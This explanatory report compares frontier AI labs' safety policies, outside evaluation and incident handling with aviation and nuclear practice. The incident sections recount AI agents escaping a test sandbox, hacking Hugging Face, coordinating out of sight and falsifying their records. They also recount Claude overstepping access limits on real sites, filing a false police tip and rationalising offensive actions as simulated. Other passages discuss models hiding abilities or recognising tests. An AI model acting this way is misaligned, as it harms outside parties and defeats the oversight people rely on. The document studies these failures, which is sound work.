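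INPO had so few members that their chief executives fitted into one room, so a laggard could not hide as it could among hundreds of chemical firms. But a small group is not essential, because Keystone worked across 103 units. Keystone instead had a narrow task with a result that staff could count every month. The US Navy had both advantages. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy set up SUBSAFE in 54 days and limited the programme to keeping water out of a submarine and letting the crew recover if it gets in. The oil spill commission notes that the Navy lost a submarine outside combat about every three years from 1915 until SUBSAFE began, and has never lost one certified under the programme. Many of the submarines lost earlier were primitive, so better engineering explains part of the improvement.

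Shared fate gives companies a reason to cooperate, but the chemical industry had a shared reputation and still did not clean up faster. In nuclear power, INPO added inspections by people who knew the work and consequences that reached the chief executive. King and Lenox suggest that a scheme needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", and Rees makes a similar point about INPO, whose members knew that the NRC could act if they did not. Consequences also have to be tied to the right measure. Ontario's hospitals were held accountable for how often they completed a checklist, whereas Keystone's units looked at how many patients had infections.

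The evidence for these conditions as causes is weak. There are only a handful of cases, and writers on safety discuss them because they are famous successes or failures, so they are a poor sample. INPO had a small membership, a shared fate, expert inspectors, an insurer and a regulator all at once, so its history cannot show which of these were necessary. The only randomised trial here tested a 19-item checklist in two Norwegian hospitals, and there is no comparable trial for the culture of a whole company. Even INPO's reform, the fastest broad reform among these cases, took about a decade to produce most of its measured gains.

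## What safety management do AI labs have now?

Frontier labs now have written safety policies, regular risk assessments and, at Anthropic, outside evaluators working on site. The oldest of these arrangements dates from September 2023. The labs produced their safety documents quickly compared with American airlines, which took twelve years to comply fully with ICAO's standard for safety management systems. But quick adoption may not improve safety. Ontario's hospitals also adopted the surgical checklist quickly, with no measurable benefit to patients.

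Most of the detailed evidence is about Anthropic, because it publishes long accounts of its own risks and lets outsiders review them. Its failings are therefore better documented than its rivals', but not necessarily worse.

### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first lab tried one out that September. Twenty companies have since promised to publish one, most at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

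The lab starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could contribute to a disaster. The most common ones involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. The lab derives a capability threshold from each threat model. At OpenAI, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it would give someone with only basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is a sensible precaution because comparing each model only with the previous one could miss a large increase in help that built up in small steps.

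Next, the lab tests whether the model reaches the threshold. Experts may question the model, or researchers may run an uplift trial, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model. The testers have to draw out everything the model can do, because a test that misses some of its abilities can make a dangerous model look harmless.

A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. Some protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without restrictions. Others use filters and monitoring to limit what users can get from the model. Under most frameworks, the lab must hold the model back if the safeguards are not ready. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at the "High" level. At the higher "Critical" level, it also requires them during development, because a sufficiently capable model could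 do harm inside the company before its release.

Ideally, both the rule's trigger and the safeguard it requires are measurable. Suppose a lab tracks how often novices complete a risky laboratory task with a model's help. Its policy might say that if the rate passes 10%, the lab can't release the model until its filters block at least 99% of a standard set of harmful requests. An outsider could then check whether the lab had followed the policy, but few real commitments are this precise.

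The method also depends on tests that can still tell models apart. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, meaning models now score so close to the top that the results barely distinguish them. The lab then has to judge from weaker evidence, such as staff surveys, whether a model has crossed the threshold.

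### Five labs on paper

The table compares five labs' frameworks as METR found them in December 2025. Anthropic has since moved to a third version of its policy.

| Lab | Dangers covered | What triggers safeguards | Rule for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations | A capability threshold, each paired with required safeguards | Yes, in the version METR compared |
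| OpenAI | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | "High" or "Critical" capability | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | The same four kinds of weapon; cyber; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | The minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm | Yes |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological threats | How far the model uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario | Yes, if Meta cannot reduce a critical risk |
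| xAI | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | Numerical thresholds that xAI "may utilize" | None |

METR looked for nine common elements in the twelve frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all nine. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had six. It lacked a rule for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing, and a timetable for tests. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a vague promise counted as much as a firm one.

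The labs also cover different risks. Google DeepMind had thresholds for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and xAI listed loss of control as one of its two main risks. Meta did not cover misalignment, loss of control or the automation of AI research.

It is often hard to tell who makes safety decisions at an AI lab, whereas an American airline has to name an accountable executive. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews and approves its threat models. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto.

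In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports a critic's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's policy drops the company's promise to slow or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary flexibility.

### How outsiders score the policies

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, made the most detailed comparison with older industries. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company on each criterion, they published a score, the quotations supporting it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

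Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The median company scored 20%, while a company combining the best practices would have scored 75%. In risk analysis the figures were 17% and 39%. One possible reason, according to Stelling and colleagues, is that labs can borrow governance from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. If so, the typical lab has neglected the part of safety management that is easiest to copy. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail. Three other companies mentioned a related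 role, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

All twelve companies scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. It would be unfair to expect a figure like aviation's one in a billion from a three-year-old practice. Most companies also scored near zero for looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet. This gap is more worrying, because airlines look for hazards largely to catch what their rules missed.

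These percentages measure how closely a document matches a particular set of criteria. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the paper, also helped to write the criteria, and other experts might weight them differently. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, that they assessed the presence of commitments, not their quality, and that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does. The AI Safety Index, produced by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, is broader. According to Stelling and colleagues, it has 33 indicators in six domains and covers practices that the frameworks leave out.

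This method is weakest at assessing culture. The SaferAI study includes risk culture as one of six headings under governance, but a policy can show only what a company says about its culture. Nuclear workers' statements about their commitment revealed little about how their plants performed, and a company's public description of its values is probably no better a guide.

### A filter that was not running

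Anthropic's record shows that a lab's practice can fall well short of its written policy. Its policy requires classifiers, filters that block answers likely to help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from then until April 2026.

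Anyone scoring the policy during those eleven months would have given Anthropic credit for the filters. In aviation terms, Anthropic had done the risk management but failed at safety assurance. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the danger was probably lower than it sounds. Still, the lapse involved one of the few catastrophic risks for which the company had a specific safeguard.

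Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, in its August 2026 risk report. The section headings listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* show that the company also disclosed mistakes in training and a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. These disclosures are a good sign of Anthropic's openness, since a company with a weak reporting culture would have kept quiet, but they also suggest weaknesses in its internal checks. Other labs may have similar gaps that nobody has found or mentioned.

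Labs do sometimes accept delays for safety, which is further evidence of how they act in practice. Amodei counts the delayed release of Anthropic's Mythos model among the decisions that cost the company money. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI put off a model release, citing a safety review. OpenAI also said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, after an AI agent it was testing had hacked another company, Hugging Face. That slowdown belongs on the reactive rung of the maturity ladder because it followed an incident. It was still a real sacrifice, and no published framework would have shown whether OpenAI was willing to make it.

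### What Anthropic argues in a risk report

A risk report is a lab's written argument that the risk from its current models is acceptable. Anthropic published a pilot version in October 2025, which it described as practice for obligations it might later have under its own policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models taking harmful actions on their own was very low but not fully negligible. Two Anthropic researchers reviewed the pilot internally, and METR reviewed it externally.

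By 2026 Anthropic was publishing these reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The 186-page August edition covers the company's models up to 15 July, among them Mythos 5 and Model 2, a more capable model that Anthropic has no plans to release. Including Model 2 was right, because employees can use an unreleased model and it can do damage. The main chapters deal with misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

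There are three ways to argue that an AI system is safe enough, as Stelling and colleagues explain. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. Anthropic uses all three. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight numbered claims, which in paraphrase are:

1. The models probably do not have strong abilities that they are hiding.
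2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
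6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

The argument depends heavily on Claim 3. Anthropic has only moderate confidence that its safeguards would hold against a thoroughly misaligned model, so it needs such a model to be very improbable. Its evidence comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, knowledge of how it trained these particular models, and tests of how they behave. Each of these alone supports a judgement of only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

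Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but a shared fault can undermine them all, as with an aircraft's backup systems. Anthropic lists one possible shared fault among its limitations, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could distort both the assessment of new models and the reassuring experience with old ones.

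Anthropic also has a review process before a model goes into internal use, and the report includes a review of the misalignment argument by Anthropic's own AI, Claude. Claude may catch errors of logic, but its review is hardly independent evidence of whether Claude is trustworthy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing Anthropic's directors, can request an external review, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not. The most thorough published checks have come from METR.

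### What METR accepted and what it doubted

In May, METR (2026) published an assessment of the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it.

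METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion, as did the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field. An FDA reviewer would normally send back an application this weak, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide, rather than supply the missing evidence. METR also reviewed a revised draft and expected Anthropic to publish something close to it, so the criticism had some effect.

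In October METR reviewed the August report's chapter on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, again agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the private version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

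A safety argument based on a model's inability to cause serious harm gets weaker as models become more capable. The models of July 2026 may have been safe because their capabilities were limited, much as the Davis-Besse reactor survived a stuck valve in 1977 partly because it was running at low power. If METR is right, Anthropic needs better safeguards or better evidence of alignment before its models become capable enough to cause serious harm. The company's change in its risk rating from "very low" to "low" suggests the safety margin is already shrinking.

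Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

METR saw much more for the two assessments it published on 5 November, including extensive private data on how AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

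The dispute is partly about wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but said it was plausible that the company had exceeded a factor of two overall. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but a reader would have thought Anthropic was further from a factor of two.

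Labs are supposed to use a threshold to decide when to do more. METR, the best-informed outsider, gave its verdicts on the July models 97 and 113 days after the date they covered, and could conclude only that the models might have crossed the threshold. A lab could have trained a stronger model in that time.

The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and a table showing which evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." There is a safety reason for this, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could shorten the time that every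 lab has to become safer. But a company would also want to keep the same information from competitors for commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell which motive decided a given redaction.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove, so an evaluator's main job should be to produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other labs could then copy what works, and scientists outside the industry could form their own views. They could also judge the evaluators, because it is hard to tell a careful evaluator from one that is friendly to the lab when only the verdict is published.

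### Evaluators inside the building

METR's deeper access comes from Amodei's promise in September 2026 that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. These are outside assessors with access close to an employee's. They would check that Anthropic followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

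*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes a team of six from the third-party evaluator METR who have Anthropic hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. The arrangement began in October. Anthropic can redact the team's risk analysis but cannot veto its publication. It could veto publication of the October review, so the terms improved within weeks.

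In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit.

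Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) addresses part of this objection. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. It wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and who understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong, which rules out most ordinary auditors. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to others. A wider group of evaluators would make Anthropic less dependent on METR, though the company would still choose them.

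Gyges's accountancy standard would have disqualified the inspectors of INPO, the American nuclear utilities' own safety body, since a third of them were on loan from the companies they inspected. Yet they found the operators asleep at Peach Bottom. Experts in a young field are usually friends with one another, but METR has still criticised Anthropic in print. METR's staffing is a more serious limit, because its six people have to understand an entire company whose systems change constantly, whereas INPO sent about 20 people to a single site.

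The most serious problem is METR's lack of authority. Peach Bottom's owner failed to act on INPO's findings until the NRC shut the plant, and METR has no regulator with that power behind it. The NTSB achieves a good deal by persuasion, but Congress created it, and no airline can cancel its access after an unwelcome finding.

Even so, the access has already been useful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering records to share with METR in August, the company found a set that its own search for security incidents had missed, which revealed a fourth incident. Preparing for outside review had therefore improved the search before METR read any of the records. Earlier in the year, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring of AI agents. METR (2026) reports that the test exposed weaknesses, though current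 models would find them very hard to exploit.

Other labs have allowed less, as far as the public record shows. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a 2026 agreement, have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but that could mean anything from a short test to an evaluator working inside the company with access to its systems.

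On paper, the leading labs have a recognisable way of managing the few dangers they have chosen to track, but the governance around it is weak. In practice they are less consistent, and much of the independent checking began only in 2026. The table compares the five labs with the older industries. Its entries on named responsibility come from the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025.

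| Organisation | Permission before use | Hazard finding | Independent checking | Named responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines and drug companies | A government agency must approve | Risk assessments or trials before use; incident reports afterwards | Government inspectors; in aviation, also the NTSB | Accountable executive; quality unit or qualified person |
| Anthropic | The company decides, after internal review | Capability tests, monitoring of internal use and a risk report every three to six months | Six METR staff with employee-like access; SecureBio and Accenture | Executive role described in detail |
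| OpenAI | The company decides; its policy requires safeguards before release at "High" | Capability tests; an internal group approves threat models | METR's pilot; METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol before release | No executive risk officer described |
| Google DeepMind | The company decides | Capability tests, with thresholds for misalignment | METR's pilot, through Google | No executive risk officer described |
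| Meta | The company decides; its policy requires a halt if it cannot reduce a critical risk | Capability tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats | METR's pilot | No executive risk officer described |
| xAI | The company decides | Numerical benchmarks, with no set timetable | Not among the companies in METR's pilot | No executive risk officer described |

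## How do AI labs report and investigate incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a long task by itself.) The break-in injured nobody, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. But OpenAI's staff had been seeing signs of trouble for about eight weeks. This is probably the most thoroughly documented public case of how a frontier lab handles a warning.

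### Three warnings in six weeks

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Who saw what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had set up among themselves, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules | The significance did not reach the leaders of incident response |
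| 27 June | On-call staff followed up an automatic alert and traced the activity to a hacking test | They advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders, called in after an outage, found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline, fixed the flaw and told the supplier; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in | Hugging Face found it and announced it on 16 July |
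| 17 July | OpenAI's staff learned of Hugging Face's announcement | They asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Security staff followed up another alert and found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face; OpenAI went public on 21 July |

On 27 June, the on-call staff who saw the second warning worked out which test was responsible and that the agents were using a message board. By OpenAI's account, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board or what it meant on 5 and 6 July. The on-call staff's findings had not reached them, much as United's warning in 1974 did not reach other airlines.

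OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' behaviour did not fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it took several kinds of specialist. This is plausible, because each specialist would have had an innocent explanation for part of the evidence. A security engineer looks for intruders, and may relax on discovering that the source is the company's own test. A researcher who notices a model cheating on a test is seeing what OpenAI describes as a common problem.

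The response on 5 July is harder to excuse, because agents had by then taken over an internal service. Staff responded quickly and told the supplier about the flaw within a day. But they treated the incident as a software fault, and the agents reached the internet by another route the day after tests resumed. On the maturity ladder, this response was bureaucratic, because staff fixed the flaw without finding out why agents kept looking for one.

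These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, since a large company's security team gets many alerts and most are harmless. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". However, its report focuses on technical lessons, and the company is separately reviewing how its staff handle such incidents, so outsiders know least about the human part of the failure.

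OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safety filters for the tests. This was reasonable, because testers can't measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But the same reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can record what a model does without changing the result. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but used it mainly on its staff's coding tools rather than on research tests. It estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI made it knowing exactly what to look for.

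### An investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI also invited outside investigators, who reported their findings and the terms of their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk is Cotra's colleague at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but the company gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

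OpenAI chose the period the reviewers could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warning in May and the discovery on 19 and 20 July. Almost all the data they reviewed dated from 7 July or later, so they also saw little about the second and third warnings. The agreement listed seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and how they reasoned. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the compromise had spread, and whether the company had investigated and responded well.

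Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. They could not have done so under those terms, which were like those of an airline that lets investigators read the flight recorder but not ask why the aircraft was flying with a known fault.

OpenAI supplied about 1.2 million entries from the message board and roughly 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, most of them very long. Three people could not read all that in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues caught some of its errors only after a while, and found that it often adopted the agents' point of view. They could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They also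 could not question the other model, which about 95% of the agents ran on, because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

To test whether the records were complete, they picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had sent each one, and concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. Their overall account of the agents' behaviour is therefore fairly dependable, though individual anecdotes may not be.

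The original plan gave the investigating team two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied much fuller data. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" during the final visit. Without OpenAI's goodwill, the investigation would have ended on schedule, and its account of what the agents were trying to do would have been considerably worse.

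Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for bringing in respected researchers, but object that the company chose them and decided what they saw. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information other than the general terms of the engagement. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from redactions they noted, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they consider the exercise an excellent precedent. They published 28 days after reaching the agreement. The NTSB took a year to investigate the collision near Reagan National Airport, but it could choose its own questions.

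### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's most useful change is that it now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. In June, the test continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. The monitoring system should now notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and the most severe alerts go out at any hour. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

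OpenAI is also writing rules on which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate and which teams must join the response. The rules will state who may pause a test, isolate a system, approve a restart or decide to notify an affected company. Part 5 requires airlines to settle similar questions in advance, whereas OpenAI is settling them after the incident. According to its report, several of the measures are still in development. To judge whether they work, outsiders would need a log of the alerts that shows how many led to a pause.

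### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin searching the records of its own hacking tests two days later, on 23 July. Anthropic found three cases in which its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and disclosed them on 30 July. ASRS alerts do roughly the same for airlines, by prompting one company to look for a fault that another has found.

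After a fourth case came to light in August, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. A first automatic pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other case as serious. Anthropic searched thoroughly once it started, but the fourth case had gone unnoticed since January.

Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic on 10 August to ask about the incidents. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released its logs or fully answered most of his questions, including how often in the past year a model inside the company had acted outside its permitted limits. He also pointed out that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested that its own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one remedy, a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape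 a test and alerts a human.

In another case, an outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. Anthropic published the assessment on 23 October, more than eleven weeks after AISI's report.

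### A false tip to the police

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a wider set of less serious events. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted forms it should have left alone, or bypassed restrictions on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It said the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

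In one of them, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found that the website had classed it as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to them.

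Anthropic's delay of more than two and a half months compares poorly with the 15 days a drug company has to report or the ten days a pilot has. Some of that time may have passed before anyone at the company noticed the tip, and a reporting deadline would not shorten that part of the delay, as the natalizumab case showed.

Anthropic was better at responding to the problem than at detecting it. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, not just for the kind of test that had gone wrong. This makes the tests less realistic, since much of what customers want from an agent involves the web. Publishing minor events was also a good sign, as a mature airline likewise wants to hear about a missing locking pin even when the flight was uneventful.

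Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Aviation's ASRS also removes names, but here Anthropic, whose model had misbehaved, decided what to leave out.

### The letter to Congress

Anthropic was less candid in a letter to Congress about the hacking incidents. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, the company called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not a sign of misaligned goals. The tests, which Anthropic's outside partner had built, were indeed misconfigured. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but Claude was online.

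But Anthropic's own research does not support such a simple explanation. Casar said Anthropic told him that Mythos 5 recognised that one of its actions would be a real attack if the environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. In a follow-up experiment, Anthropic altered the record to make it clearer that the setting was not simulated, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. The company described Claude's conduct as misaligned, but only narrowly, because the model kept trying throughout to solve the exercise it had been given. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

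Anthropic later walked back the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. The two explanations call for different remedies. If a wrong setting caused the incidents, a lab needs to check its settings. If the model also tends to explain away evidence that it is doing harm, the lab has to change how it trains the model, and Congress has to consider what the same model might do after someone else's mistake.

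### What labs must report by law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
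- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a loss of control or a model's help with a biological weapon.

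New York and Illinois have laws similar to SB 53. In the European Union, labs can sign a code of practice that explains how to meet their duties under the AI Act, including the duty to report serious incidents. The main deadlines are as follows.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 (California) | Discovery that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
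| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Learning of a safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The European categories are broader, because a serious cybersecurity breach can count even if nobody is injured. If the code covered the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had until about 25 July to send its first report. It is less clear how the code applies to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the incident, was on the market.

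### Why the Hugging Face case fell below California's threshold

At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

This is probably a correct reading of the law. The incident caused no deaths or injuries, and nobody has suggested damage near $1 billion. That leaves the provision on deception, which could be relevant because Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, though a lawyer might reply that OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking, not deception.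 Even if that argument succeeded, the state would have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The problem is more the threshold than the officials who applied it. The NTSB investigated the Air Canada near miss although nobody was hurt, and the FDA can act against a factory before a bad batch reaches a patient. Under SB 53, a loss of control mostly has to injure or kill someone before it meets the threshold. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said that no frontier company's models had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it.

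A lower threshold would not have sped up OpenAI's announcement, because the company went public the day after it recognised its own agents' part in the break-in, and California would have allowed it until 4 August. Compulsory reporting is mainly useful for catching incidents that companies choose not to announce. Mission Local reports that the public learned from Reuters, not OpenAI, of an incident in May in which agents took over a German website. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier, stricter bill would have covered the Hugging Face case. OpenAI opposed that bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, but since the incident the company's leaders have called for SB 53 to be stronger.

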